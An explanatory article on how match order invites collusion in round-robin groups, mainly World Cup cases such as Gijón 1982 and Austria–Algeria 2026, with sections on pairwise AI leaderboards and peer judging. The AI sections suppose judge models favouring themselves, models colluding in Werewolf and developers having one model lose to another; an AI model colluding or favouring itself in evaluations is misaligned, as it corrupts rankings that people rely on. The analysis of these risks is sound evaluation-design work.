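# Match order and collusion in round-robin rankings of AI systems

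## Round-robin ranking and how AI systems are compared in pairs

In a round-robin tournament, or round robin, every entrant meets every other. Football leagues use the format, and so do some rankings of AI systems, where the entrants are language models and a match may be a game of chess. Devriesere, Csató and Goossens (2024) point out in *Tournament design*, their review of the field, that the order of the matches can strongly affect a tournament's fairness and outcome.

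Suppose three entrants, A, B and C, are competing for two places in the next stage. A plays B, then A plays C, then B plays C. A is idle during the last match, while B and C know both earlier results. If some score would send B and C through and eliminate A, they have a reason to aim for it, and they may not need to discuss it.

For similar collusion to happen when people rank AI systems by comparing them in pairs, the entrants, or somebody acting for them, would have to know the current standings. Some result would have to suit both sides, and they would have to be able to produce it. The order of the matches would also have to matter, either because it affects what the entrants know or because the ranking method depends on it. No published experiment appears to have tested match-order collusion between AI models directly, so the case for it rests on research into sport, measurements of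 how AI rankings behave, and a fair amount of inference from one to the other.

### Nothing to play for, or something to share

Most round robins follow a fixed order, which the organisers set before the first match. The alternative is a result-dependent order, in which earlier results determine which match comes next. *A new competition format to avoid collusion in three-team sports tournaments* (2023) proposes such an order for groups of three.

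With a fixed match order, B and C can be in very different positions before their last match. Suppose a win earns three points and a draw earns one, and teams with equal points are ranked by goal difference, then by goals scored.

| | Dead rubber | Collusion opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | B wins 1–0 | 0–0 |
| A against C | C wins 1–0 | 0–0 |
| Points before the last match | B 3, C 3, A 0 | A 2, B 1, C 1 |
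| If B beats C | B and C go through | B and A go through |
| If C beats B | B and C go through | C and A go through |
| If they draw 1–1 | B and C go through | B and C go through |
| If they draw 0–0 | B and C go through | All three are level; a further tie-break decides |

A dead rubber is a match whose result can no longer change what either side gets. In the right-hand column, by contrast, a defeat would eliminate either B or C. A 1–1 draw keeps both in, because all three teams then finish on two points with the same goal difference, and A goes out for not having scored. This is a collusion opportunity, a state of the table in which some result benefits both sides at a third party's expense. Collusion is when the two sides act together to produce such a result, whether by agreement or tacitly.

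In *Fixing Match-Fixing*, Chater, Arrondel and colleagues (2018) give a test for whether a match is collusive, competitive or stakeless. They define each team's target as the least demanding result that gives it the best chance of qualifying. When neither team is indifferent to the result, the match is collusive if some score meets both targets, as when West Germany met Austria at Gijón in 1982, and competitive if no score does. A match is stakeless if at least one team is indifferent, so the category includes more than dead rubbers, in which both teams are.

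They consider stakeless matches less harmful than collusive ones. Everyone knows beforehand that a team with nothing at stake may rest its best players, although this disadvantages rivals who had to face the full side. In a collusive match, spectators expect a real contest, and if the score that suits both teams occurs, the teams cannot prove their innocence even if they played honestly.

Throwing a match means losing or underperforming on purpose, and a team can do it alone. A team that has already qualified may prefer second place in its group if the winner will meet stronger opponents in the next round. Chater and colleagues suspect that this may have happened in England and Belgium's group at the 2018 World Cup. A match is therefore "dead" only relative to a list of prizes, and that list is wrong if it omits something the teams care about.

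Real tables are also less clear-cut than the invented one. Csató and Gyimesi (2026), in *A probabilistic match classification model for low-scoring sports*, simulated the last round of the 2024/25 Conference League, a European club competition, ten thousand times. In Borac Banja Luka's match against Omonia, a goalless draw gave the two clubs a 100 and a 98 per cent chance of going through. A one-goal defeat would have cut Borac's chance to about 50 per cent and Omonia's to 29. Csató and Gyimesi call such a match "defensive" and reserve "collusive" for cases where a result guarantees both sides the best available prize. The difference probably matters little to the players. No team was idle here either, since all the matches in that round took place at the same time.

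### From pair results to a ranking

A computer can check an AI system's answer to a sum, but there is no direct measure of how good a letter of condolence is. For tasks like the letter, it is easier to put two answers side by side and ask which is better. Sports differ in much the same way, since a stopwatch measures performance directly in some, while in most the only evidence is who beat whom.

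An aggregation rule turns the results into a ranking. Adding up points works tolerably well when every entrant has faced every other, but badly when some have had easier opponents, as is usual on a leaderboard with hundreds of models. Evaluators therefore tend to use rules that take the opponent's strength into account.

The Bradley-Terry model gives each entrant a single positive number, its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, then

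P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

If system A has a strength of 3 and system B has a strength of 1, A should win 3/(3 + 1), or 75 per cent, of their matches. Nobody can observe the strengths directly, so a computer finds the set of strengths that makes all the recorded results together most probable. Evaluators often count a draw as half a win for each side, and they usually convert the strengths to a more familiar scale. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, multiply the base-10 logarithm of the strength by 400, so a strength ratio of 3 to 1 becomes a gap of about 191 points.

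That scale comes from Elo updating, which the physicist Arpad Elo developed and which FIFA, football's world governing body, has adopted for its world ranking. Elo updating handles one match at a time:

new rating of A = old rating of A + K × (S − E)

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

After each match, the Elo system changes model A's rating by K × (S − E), where S is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, E is the score the two ratings predict for A, and K caps how far one match can move a rating. *MTalk-Bench* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a test of speech models, starts every model at 1,000 and sets K to 4. When two newcomers meet, E is 0.5, so the winner moves to 1,002 and the loser to 998. Each update starts from the ratings the previous one left, so the final scores can depend on the order of the matches, as *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language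 Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) notes. A Bradley-Terry fit instead uses all the results at once.

People use the name "Elo" for both Elo ratings and Bradley-Terry scores. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) observe in *Leaderboard Hacking* that the best-known AI leaderboard publishes what many call Elo scores but actually fits a Bradley-Terry model and rescales the result to Elo's range. Yin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) give the Elo update in *Decentralized Arena* but estimate their scores by logistic regression on the whole set of comparisons, which amounts to a weighted Bradley-Terry fit. To know whether match order can affect a leaderboard's scores, one has to check how they are computed rather than rely on the name.

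### People or an outside model compare two answers

The leaderboard Fleisig and colleagues had in mind is Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a request, reads two anonymous answers and votes for the better one. The site then reveals which models wrote them. Only votes cast before the names appear count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

On 22 November 2026 the text leaderboard held 9,241,799 votes on 427 models. Two Google models led it, Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,527 points and Gemini 4 Argon with 1,520, both at their "High" setting (Arena, 2026). By the formula above, voters should prefer a model with a seven-point lead in about 51 per cent of direct meetings. Because leads can be this small, Arena also publishes a rank spread for each model, the range between the best and worst rank that the margins of error allow.

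Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a system that chooses models for comparison at random instead of following a fixed schedule. Each public model typically has the same chance of being chosen, though new and leading models have a higher chance, and the scoring corrects for this difference. Votes keep arriving, so there is no last match that two entrants could wait for.

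The models also have little opportunity to collude, because each one answers a stranger's request and the voter picks the winner. Voters and developers have more opportunity. Voters can act together if they can work out which model wrote which answer. Developers have a commercial interest in the result, and Arena lets them test several unreleased variants of a model before making one public. Fleisig and colleagues treat both groups as possible manipulators.

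An outside model can take the voter's place, which is much cheaper, but this adds another possible source of bias. The judge may favour one side, and its developer may have a model in the running. A judge can easily be a competitor too. Du and colleagues used three models as judges alongside their human evaluators, and two of them, GPT-4o Realtime and Qwen-Omni-Turbo, were also entrants. GPT-4o Realtime's votes put GPT-4o Realtime first overall, while the human votes put it fourth. Self-preference may have played a part, but these figures don't establish it, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not competing, also put GPT-4o Realtime first.

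### Models play each other

When models play a game against each other, the rules decide who won, so no judge is needed. Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, runs such contests under the name Game Arena. The paper *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a full round robin among leading models of early 2026. Each pair played 40 games of chess, 20 with each colour, and 20,000 hands of poker. The researchers rated the models' chess with a Bradley-Terry fit and their poker by winnings.

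This comes closest to the three-team group, because the entrants themselves produce the result and could in principle choose it. But at each move in the chess games, a model receives only the current position and the moves so far, which isn't enough to work out which result would help it in the tournament. In poker, a model also sees the earlier hands of the same 100-hand session, including the cards its opponent held. It can learn a good deal about its opponent from these, but nothing about the other entrants.

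The organisers partly set the models' aims. The poker prompt instructs each model to maximise its expected winnings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explain that without this instruction a model might reasonably play for something else, such as protecting its chips or entertaining the audience. Unlike a footballer, who already wants to qualify, a language model may have no aim of finishing high in the table unless its training or prompt gives it one.

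The possible colluders are therefore the models and their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each had three models in the field, and a company with several entries could gain if one of them lost to another at the right moment. This motive is only theoretical. The organisers accessed every model through its public interface with default settings, so a developer would probably have had to build the behaviour in beforehand. Werewolf, the third game, gives the models themselves more opportunity to collude. Eight players with secret roles talk in ordinary language and vote each other out, so a model could in principle favour another player against the interests of its own side.

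A full round robin also needs many games when the field is large, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of entrants. By November 2026 Game Arena had moved to adaptive pairing, which uses the results so far to decide which comparisons need more matches. Plomecka and colleagues estimate that this cuts the number of games by about 62 per cent.

### The ranked models judge each other

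In a three-team group, the idle team has no say in the last match. Under peer judging, the models being ranked also judge each other's matches, so the idle model decides who wins the last one.

Yin and colleagues ranked 66 models by having models judge one another's answers. They began with six, each of which judged all the others but not itself. They then added each further model by a kind of bisection. The new model was compared with the one in the middle of the list, the remaining models voted on whose answers were better, and the new model moved to the upper or lower half for its next comparison. A final round compared it with its nearest neighbours. The resulting order correlated at up to 0.97 with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, so the models' votes evidently reflected real differences in quality. But the method also gives more weight to judges with higher scores, so a model's position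 in the ranking determines how much it influences the positions of the others.

Designs differ in how much they let a model do. In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), every model ranks a shuffled, anonymous set of answers that includes its own. *Agents-as-Peers* (2026) has the same twelve models set the tasks, answer them and judge the answers. Its peer scores agreed well with the known correct answers on two standard tests, but whether the judges could see which model wrote each answer made a measurable difference. This matters for collusion because a judge can hardly return a favour without knowing who wrote the answer.

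Recusal is the obvious safeguard against models voting for themselves. In *Reconstruction* (2026), Chen, Fei and colleagues had four models guess the central idea of a published paper from its bibliography. The guesses then competed in a Swiss tournament, which has a limited number of rounds and mostly pairs entrants with similar records. Models did not judge matches involving their own guesses, so the other two judged each match. The judges still weren't disinterested, because each had a guess in the same tournament that might have to face the winner.

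## Why the last match of a three-team group invites collusion

The most notorious example comes from a group of four. At the 1982 World Cup, West Germany, Austria, Algeria and Chile were competing for two places in the next round, with two points for a win. Algeria beat West Germany 2–1, lost 2–0 to Austria and, on 24 June, beat Chile 3–2. West Germany and Austria played the group's last match the next day in the Spanish city of Gijón. Both knew the table, which Chater and colleagues reproduce:

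| Team | Played | Points | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 2 | 4 | +3 |
| Algeria | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| West Germany | 2 | 2 | +2 |
| Chile | 3 | 0 | −5 |

A German win by one or two goals would put both West Germany and Austria through. A draw, an Austrian win or a heavier German win would let Algeria through instead of one of them. West Germany scored after ten minutes, and for the remaining eighty minutes they almost stopped playing while the crowd booed. Algeria protested officially, but nobody ever proved that the teams had fixed the match, according to BBC Sport's *World Cup: Algeria victims of 1982 'disgrace'*.

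FIFA's remedy was to have the last two matches in each group kick off at the same time. Two teams find it harder to aim for a convenient score when the other match may still change which scores are convenient. But the remedy only works if every team has an opponent in the last round, and in a group of three or five, one team has to sit out.

In January 2017 FIFA nevertheless chose 16 groups of three for the 2026 World Cup, with the top two teams in each advancing. In *Risk of Collusion*, Guyon (2020) worked out exactly when the two teams playing the last match in such a group can collude to eliminate the third.

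### Which results leave the idle team exposed

The match order, points and tie-breaks are the same as in the earlier example, so A is idle while B plays C.

| A's two results | A's points | Can B and C push A out? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two wins | 6 | No, A is through | |
| A win and a draw | 4 | No, A is through | |
| A win and a loss, goal difference above zero | 3 | No | |
| A win and a loss, goal difference zero | 3 | Yes | A beats B 1–0, C beats A 1–0, B beats C 2–1 |
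| A win and a loss, goal difference below zero | 3 | Yes | A beats B 1–0, C beats A 2–0, B beats C 1–0 |
| Two draws | 2 | Yes | A draws 0–0 with both, B and C draw 1–1 |
| A draw and a loss | 1 | Yes | A and B draw 0–0, C beats A 1–0, B and C draw |
| Two losses | 0 | A is already out | |

With four points or more, A is safe because it has beaten at least one opponent. That opponent has no points yet and can reach three at most.

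Suppose A has drawn with B and lost to C, which leaves it with one point. Any draw between B and C then gives B two points, which puts it ahead of A, and gives C four, which wins the group. C was already certain to finish above A, but a draw also secures first place, so C has little reason to refuse it.

If A drew both its matches, B and C can both advance on goals scored, as in the earlier example, by playing a higher-scoring draw than either of A's. After two 1–1 draws, they would need at least 2–2.

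Now suppose A beat B and lost to C. B has no points, so it must win the last match to catch A. If it does, all three teams finish on three points and goal difference decides the ranking. Every goal one team scores is conceded by another, so the three goal differences add up to zero. If A's is positive, B's and C's add up to less than zero, so at least one of them must finish below A, whatever the score.

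If A's goal difference is negative, B and C can both finish above it. B only has to beat C by the same margin by which it lost to A. B's goal difference is then zero and C's is still positive, so C wins the group despite losing its last match. Guyon calls this an "aggravated" risk because the team that agrees to lose gives up nothing.

The Gijón match fits this pattern if we leave out Chile, which lost to all three other teams. Algeria had already beaten West Germany by one goal and lost to Austria by two. West Germany had to win to advance, Austria would still advance if it lost narrowly, and West Germany won by one goal.

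When A's goal difference is zero, B and C can still collude, but it is harder. In the table's example, a 1–0 win for B would leave all three teams level on everything, a 2–1 win would put B and C through, and a 3–1 win would eliminate C. Two teams can settle for a goalless draw without communicating, but they would probably need an explicit agreement to produce a 2–1 result.

Guyon assumes that teams want to win the group, which gives them some reason to keep attacking, but he doubts that this reason is strong enough in practice. At the 2018 World Cup, a goalless draw between Denmark and France put Denmark through and gave France first place. Denmark's coach said afterwards that his team needed one point and would have been "stupid to open up a lot of space" against such good counter-attackers.

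### How often the opportunity arises

For three equally strong teams, the risk follows from the list of cases. Let p be each side's chance of winning a match, so that the chance of a draw is 1 − 2p. Let q be the chance that A's goal difference is zero or below, given that it has one win and one loss. If A's two results are independent, the dangerous cases have these probabilities:

a draw and a loss, in either order: 2p(1 − 2p)

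two draws: (1 − 2p)²

a win and a loss, in either order, with goal difference zero or below: 2qp²

The top two lines share the factor 1 − 2p. Taking it out leaves (1 − 2p)(2p + 1 − 2p), which is just 1 − 2p. The total is therefore

P(collusion opportunity) = 1 − 2p + 2qp²

Guyon tries p = 3/8, so that a quarter of matches are draws, and q = 0.6. Between equal teams, q should be somewhat above one half, because A's goal difference is as likely to be positive as negative and zero also counts as dangerous. The formula gives 0.25 + 2 × 0.6 × 9/64, or about 0.42. With 16 such groups, at least one opportunity for collusion is practically certain.

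Seeding the draw makes World Cup groups unbalanced, so Guyon also analyses a group with a strong, a middling and a weak team. He uses invented but plausible probabilities. He argues that past World Cups would be a poor guide, since many of the 16 additional teams would be much weaker than the teams at recent tournaments.

In this group, the risk depends heavily on which team is idle in the last match. It is about 15 per cent if the strongest team is idle, because that team has usually qualified by then, and about 50 per cent if either of the others is. Across 16 such groups, opportunities to collude would arise in two or three groups on average with the strongest team idle, and in eight with one of the others idle. Even if all the groups were much more lopsided, with a risk of about 6 per cent each when the strongest team is idle, the chance of at least one opportunity in the tournament would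 still be above 60 per cent.

So organisers who settle on a fixed order should let the strongest team play the first two matches. This would reduce the overall risk of collusion, but only the team sitting out the last match can be a victim, so in every group the team that had earned the best seeding would bear all the remaining risk. If it went through, it would get extra rest before the next round as some compensation. The last round of group matches would feature none of the top seeds.

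### Banning draws

FIFA reportedly considered banning draws because so many of the dangerous cases involve them. A penalty shootout would settle every level match, with three points for the winner and none for the loser. In Guyon's illustrative group, this lowers the risk from about 15 to 10 per cent if the strongest team sits out the last match, and from about 50 to 33 per cent otherwise. The risk falls because shootouts can decide earlier whether A advances. After two level matches, A is through if it won both shootouts and out if it lost both.

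The ban also creates an opportunity to collude. Suppose A beats B 1–0 and loses 3–0 to C, and then B and C are level at 0–0 after ninety minutes. C will win the group whatever happens in the shootout. If C wins the shootout, A finishes second. If C misses its penalties on purpose, B moves up to three points and overtakes A on goal difference. C can therefore choose which opponent to eliminate, and it can easily pass off the missed penalties as bad luck.

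Another suggestion was to give two points for winning a shootout and one for losing it. Guyon found that this creates slightly more opportunities for collusion than the three-or-nothing rule, despite allowing more points totals, but fewer than ordinary draws. A team that loses two shootouts now has two points and can still go through, so B and C can still collude to eliminate it. A team could also still lose a shootout deliberately. In all his comparisons, the choice of idle team affected the risk more than the points system did.

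If FIFA insisted on groups of three with two teams advancing, Guyon preferred to match the best group winners across the whole tournament with the weakest runners-up in the next round. A team that settled for a draw could then face a harder opponent. But no team would know its next opponent or venue until the last group had finished, and the last teams to play would have the advantage of knowing which opponent each result would bring them.

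### What is at stake for the two teams

Chater and colleagues simulated a group in the same format 15,000 times for each choice of idle team, using a model of football scores fitted to 192 World Cup matches. They then used their test to classify each last match as competitive, stakeless or collusive.

| Idle team | Competitive | Stakeless | Collusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 89% | 8% | 3% |
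| Middle | 68% | 23% | 8% |
| Weakest | 16% | 79% | 5% |

These collusive shares are far below Guyon's figures. Different assumptions about the teams' strengths must explain some of the gap, but much of it seems to come from different definitions. When A has a draw and a loss, the team that beat A is already sure of its place, so Chater and colleagues classify the match as stakeless. Guyon counts it as an opportunity for collusion, and this case alone contributes 19 of the 42 percentage points in his balanced example. The simulation also ignores goals scored, so when A has two draws, or a win and a loss that cancel out, no result puts both B and C ahead of A, and the match counts as competitive. With these cases excluded, only the Gijón pattern counts as collusive.

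The simulated figures therefore probably underestimate how often some result suits both teams, and Guyon's overestimate how often both need such a result. Both analyses support making the strongest team the idle one in the last match. A further reason from the simulation is that, if the weakest team is idle, both its opponents have usually beaten it and are already through, so the last match is seldom competitive.

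Truta (2018), however, in *FIFA Does it Right*, used the group matches of six past World Cups to predict that groups of three would not increase the number of non-competitive matches. Truta too recommended that the seeded team play in the group's first two matches. Guyon rejects the method because the additional teams would be unlike past finalists, which is also the reason he gives for making up his own numbers.

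### Third places bring the problem back

In 2023, FIFA dropped its plan to use groups of three at the 2026 World Cup. The tournament instead had 12 groups of four, with the top two in each group and the eight best third-placed teams advancing. This raised the number of matches from 80 to 104. Guyon had listed the new format among his alternatives, and *Increasing competitiveness by imbalanced groups* (2025) suggests that research of this kind may have prompted the change.

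When only the top two advance from a group of four, simultaneous last matches work fairly well against collusion. *Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments* (Csató and Gyimesi, 2026) lists 15 possible situations before the last round. Two opponents can guarantee each other a place in only one of them, where both have four points, the other two teams have one each, and a draw is enough. Germany and the United States were in this position in 2014. In 64,000 simulated matches based on the World Cups from 2010 to 2022, about 1 per cent were collusive in this strict sense.

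However, simultaneous matches don't stop teams from following the other score. In 2018 Japan was losing 1–0 to Poland when it learned that Senegal had conceded a goal in the group's other match. Japan was now level with Senegal on points, goal difference and goals scored, but ranked ahead because it had fewer yellow cards. Poland was already out and happy to leave with a win. Both teams stopped attacking, although a Senegal equaliser would have eliminated Japan.

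Tie-break rules can also make the other match irrelevant. At the 2004 European Championship, a 2–2 draw between Denmark and Sweden would put both through whatever Italy did against Bulgaria. The organisers separated teams level on points by their results against one another, so scoring more goals against Bulgaria could not help Italy. The match ended 2–2, and the Italians suspected a fix, though Guyon notes that both teams seemed to be trying to win. FIFA adopted head-to-head results as its main tie-break for 2026. *On head-to-head results as tie-breaker and consequent opportunities for collusion* (2022) had already found, for the European Championship, that this rule makes collusion considerably more likely in groups of four.

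Ranking third-placed teams across groups also weakens the safeguard. Each third-placed team competes with those from eleven other groups, which finish at different times. Chater and colleagues compare these teams to a "virtual" group whose members play one after another. A third-placed team that has finished its matches is in the same position as the idle team in a group of three, while the teams in the last group to play know exactly what results they need.

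In their simulations of that last group, between 3 and 10 per cent of last-round matches were collusive, compared with 1 to 2 per cent when only the top two advance. The highest figure came from pairing the strongest team with the weakest and the two middle teams with each other. The middle teams are then often second and third in the table, where a draw may suit both. Yet this was the best of the three orders under the old rules, so a schedule that limits collusion under one set of qualifying rules may encourage it under another.

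Csató and Gyimesi object that the last group is the worst case, since teams in earlier groups don't know what result they will need. They also discuss a parallel study by Medina (2026), which found that teams in later groups are more tempted to play for a convenient result. According to Medina, teams do draw more often when a draw benefits them.

Before the last round of group matches at the 2026 World Cup, Scotland had three points and had to play Brazil in one of the first groups to finish, without knowing whether a narrow defeat would be enough to advance. Austria and Algeria, in the last group, would know this before they played, as The Standard's *Ghosts of Gijon linger as new World Cup format encourages collusion* (2026) pointed out three days before their match.

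### Austria against Algeria, 27 June 2026

Austria and Algeria each had three points before they played each other. Argentina had already won the group, so its simultaneous match against Jordan did not matter to Austria or Algeria. A draw would send Austria through in second place and Algeria in third, but if either side won, Iran would take the last qualifying place. Iran, which had drawn all three of its matches in another group, had finished playing the day before, as Algeria had in 1982.

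Algeria even had some reason to prefer a draw to a win. A win would have meant second place and a match against Spain, the European champions, while a draw meant third place and a match against Switzerland, which AsiaOne's *Austria and Algeria draw 3-3 at World Cup to advance* (2026) describes as a potentially easier opponent.

*Malgré un scénario dingue, Algérie - Autriche suscite la polémique* (Pardon, 2026) reports that both teams played to win for an hour. Austria led twice and Algeria equalised twice, the second time in the 60th minute. After a drinks break, the teams passed the ball around for long spells without trying to attack. Then, in the third minute of stoppage time, Algeria's captain, Riyad Mahrez, made it 3–2, a result that would have eliminated Austria and sent Iran through. Three minutes later, Sasa Kalajdzic headed Austria's equaliser. The match ended 3–3 and both teams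 went through, while Iran finished ninth among the third-placed teams, one place too low to advance.

Austria's coach, Ralf Rangnick, said that after a 3–3 draw nobody could assume the teams had an agreement (The Kathmandu Post, *Rangnick dismisses collusion talk after Austria, Algeria play out six-goal thriller*, 2026). Mahrez's goal counts against a firm agreement to draw, because it put Austria on the verge of elimination and would have sent Algeria to play Spain. The equaliser is much weaker evidence, because Austria needed a goal whether or not the teams had an understanding.

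Neither goal explains the slow play that came before. Rangnick maintained that the players were still trying to win in the last 15 minutes, but reporters at several outlets disagreed. Prothom Alo's *Algeria, Austria draw to advance in World Cup, Iran eliminated* (2026) describes both teams as apparently settling for a draw. It is quite possible that they did so tacitly and that Mahrez took a chance when he saw one.

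Each team may simply have been careful. At 2–2, neither team could improve its chance of going through by scoring again, but either would have gone out if it conceded. A sensible coach would stop taking risks in that position without considering what the opponent wanted. If both coaches reasoned this way, the match would look much the same as if the teams had made a pact.

Anyone could see the opportunity to collude from the table before kick-off, but evidence of an agreement is harder to find. Kabbour (2026) wrote in *The Algeria-Austria Draw Left Football's Integrity in Question*, five days after the match, that the Iranian federation had published no evidence of one and that FIFA was reportedly not expected to investigate. Such evidence does occasionally emerge. In October 2017, Peru and Colombia stopped attacking each other at 1–1 in a World Cup qualifier because the score suited both.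 Television pictures showed Colombia's captain, Radamel Falcao, talking to his opponents, and Guyon cites a newspaper report that Falcao later admitted discussing a draw with them.

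## Letting earlier results set the match order in sport

Organisers can rarely prove that two teams had an agreement, but they can give teams fewer opportunities to make one. In a group of three, those opportunities depend largely on which team is idle in the last match. A fixed order decides this before anyone knows how the teams will perform. José Troyano, a computer scientist at the University of Seville, proposed deciding it after the first match instead, in *A new competition format to avoid collusion in three-team sports tournaments*.

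His rule works like this:

1. A plays B. If they draw, a penalty shootout follows, and its winner gets two points and its loser one.
2. The winner of the match or shootout plays C.
3. The loser plays C in the last match.

The winner of the first match therefore always sits out the last one, and that team is hard to eliminate. Every pair still meets, which is not true of the adaptive pairing used for some AI rankings. C always plays the last two matches, so only A and B have to wait for the first result to learn when they play again.

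Suppose A draws 0–0 with both opponents. Under a fixed order, B and C can then eliminate A by drawing 1–1. Under Troyano's rule, A and B would have had a shootout. If A won it, A would have three points before the last match, and B and C would have one each. A would already be through, because a draw would take B and C to only two points, and if either won, the other would stay on one. If B won the shootout, B would sit out the last match and A would play in it.

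### Troyano's simulation

Troyano simulated each format 10,000 times, drawing random scores from the distribution of goals in past World Cup matches. He counted how often a last match had some possible result that would put both teams in the top two. He separated these cases into "high risk", where fewer than half of the possible results suit both teams, and "low risk", where more than half do. He considers only the high-risk cases collusion in the strict sense, because the teams have to aim for a particular result.

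| | Three teams, fixed order | Three teams, result-dependent order | Four teams, fixed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some result qualifies both teams | 50.18% | 21.07% | 12.23% |
| High risk | 18.31% | 6.74% | 5.34% |
| Low risk | 12.27% | 13.98% | 4.74% |
| High and low risk added together | 30.58% | 20.72% | 10.08% |

From the high-risk figures, he concludes that groups of three with his rule are about as safe as the traditional groups of four.

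The high-risk and low-risk figures should add up to nearly the figure in the top row, since the definitions leave out only cases where exactly half the results suit both teams. For three teams in a fixed order, the sum is almost 20 percentage points too low. One possible reason is that Troyano left dead rubbers out of the second count. If the idle team has lost both its matches, every result qualifies the other two, so their match belongs in the top row but carries little risk of collusion. The paper doesn't explain the gap, and dead rubbers probably account for only part of it.

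### Which dangerous cases disappear

Readers can check the rule by hand using Guyon's list of dangerous cases and his illustrative numbers for three equal teams. Each team wins a match with probability p = 3/8, and a team with one win and one loss has a goal difference of zero or below with probability q = 0.6. The right-hand column below is a new calculation, not Guyon's or Troyano's.

| Idle team's results | Fixed order | Result-dependent order |
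|---|---|---|
| A loss, then a draw | p(1 − 2p) = 9.375% | 0 |
| A draw, then a loss | p(1 − 2p) = 9.375% | p(1 − 2p) = 9.375% |
| Two draws | (1 − 2p)² = 6.25% | 0 |
| A win and a loss, goal difference zero or below | 2qp² = 16.875% | 2qp² = 16.875% |
| Total | 41.875% | 26.25% |

The risk of collusion falls from about 42 to about 26 per cent. A team that loses the first match always plays in the last one, so the team sitting out the last match can no longer have a loss followed by a draw. If that team has drawn twice, there is no longer a risk because the winner of a shootout gets an extra point.

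The risk of collusion remains when a team draws its first match and loses its second. Suppose A draws with B, wins the shootout and then loses to C. C has three points, A two and B one. Any draw between B and C brings B at least level with A on two points. If they are level, B goes through on goal difference because A has lost a match and B has not.

The rule doesn't change the probability of the Gijón pattern, in which the idle team has a win and a loss. With a fixed order, A gets those two results with probability 2p², since they can come in either order. Under Troyano's rule, the first match has a winner with probability 2p, and that winner then loses to C with probability p, which again gives 2p². The loser of the first match can still beat C by a score that puts both of them ahead of the idle team.

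These totals are reasonably close to the top row of Troyano's table. Adding the 14 per cent of groups in which the idle team loses twice brings the fixed-order total to 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent in his table. Under his rule no idle team can lose twice, and the total is 26 per cent, compared with his 21 per cent.

Troyano's high-risk figure of 6.74 per cent is harder to accept. The Gijón pattern works only if the loser of the first match wins the last one. That happens in fewer than half of the possible results, so all these cases should count as high risk. They make up 17 per cent of groups in the hand calculation. Even if q is one half, its lowest possible value for equal teams, they would make up 14 per cent, twice Troyano's figure. His paper describes the random generator too briefly to show where the difference comes from. The rule seems to reduce the number of opportunities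 for collusion considerably, but the claim that it makes groups of three about as safe as groups of four looks doubtful.

It is also unclear how much the rule improves on a well-chosen fixed order. In Guyon's unbalanced group, a fixed order in which the strongest team sits out the last match reduces the risk from about 50 to 15 per cent. Troyano suggests having the two strongest teams play the first match. This would probably reduce the risk under his rule too, but his simulation appears to treat all teams as equally strong.

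### Breaking ties partly by chance

The Gijón pattern depends on B and C working out which score will leave A last of three teams on equal points. Stronka (2024) combines a result-dependent match order with a lottery for breaking ties, and the lottery makes that calculation unreliable. *On head-to-head results as tie-breaker and consequent opportunities for collusion* describes the lottery as biased and based on goal differences, so a better goal difference presumably improves a team's chances without guaranteeing its place.

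According to Csató and Gyimesi, these measures reduce the expected number of matches with a collusive outcome from 5.5 to 0.26. If these figures cover the 16 groups FIFA had planned, the rate falls from about one group in three to one in sixty.

The lottery seems to help most in cases where a result-dependent order doesn't. When all three teams finish on three points, B and C can no longer be sure of eliminating A. The lottery also weakens the remaining opportunity to collude after a draw and a loss, because a draw between B and C only brings B level with A. C could still let B win so that both go through, but C would give up first place. The drawback is that a team can be eliminated by lot despite having the better goal difference, which players and supporters might resent more than a suspicious draw.

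### Whether it pays to lose first

Troyano's rule gives the loser of the first match the advantage of playing last, when it knows exactly what result it needs. If that advantage were large enough, a team might lose its first match on purpose to get it.

In *First-mover advantage in round-robin tournaments* (2017), Krumer, Megidish and Sela studied tournaments with three equal players, one prize and positions fixed in advance. They found that the player who competes in the first and last matches has the best chance of winning. Troyano's rule gives this position to the loser, but the finding does not establish this objection, because nobody in the model has to lose a match to get the best position.

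The best position also changes when two players win a prize. *Tournament schedules and incentives in a double round-robin tournament with four teams* (2022) cites later work in which Krumer and colleagues found that the player in the second and third matches then does best. Under Troyano's rule, that player is always C, so neither A nor B can get that position by losing.

*Sequential Round-Robin Tournaments with Multiple Prizes* (Laica, Lauber and Sahm, 2017) calculates how large these advantages are. In one version of its model, the player who makes more effort wins the match, but each player's effort reduces their own payoff, win or lose. With a fixed order and two equal prizes, the player in the last two matches wins a prize 71 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for the player in the first and last matches and 64 per cent for the player in the first two. The late player benefits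 because the winner of the first match already has a good chance of a prize and so makes less effort in the second. *Optimal and fair prizing in sequential round-robin tournaments* (Lauber, March and Sahm, 2023) reports a laboratory experiment in which the late player also had an advantage when the prizes were equal.

Laica and colleagues analysed an order in which the winner of the first match plays next, which is Troyano's rule without draws. Under their equations, winning the first match is worth 3/4 of a prize and losing it is worth 13/48 (about 0.27), after subtracting the expected cost of later effort, so a player would be worse off losing on purpose. The equations also imply that the winner finishes in the top two about 80 per cent of the time and the loser 50 per cent.

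All these figures are for the case where first and second place are equally valuable. If second place is worth exactly half as much as first, the order of matches gives nobody an advantage in this model, even under the winner-first order. Laica and colleagues estimate that second place is actually worth about 47 per cent as much as first, based on how group winners fared against runners-up in the next round of past World Cups and European Championships. For World Cups alone, they estimate 29 per cent.

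Football also has draws, and teams can collude, neither of which the model allows for. With the same numbers as before, a hand calculation gives these chances of going through under Troyano's rule:

| How the first match ends, and what follows | Its winner goes through | Its loser goes through |
|---|---|---|
| Decided in play, then everyone tries to win | 95% | 37.5% |
| Decided in play, then the last two teams use every collusion opportunity | 77.5% | At most 56% |
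| Decided by shootout, then everyone tries to win | 77% | 59% |
| Decided by shootout, then the last two teams use every collusion opportunity | 62.5% | 73% |

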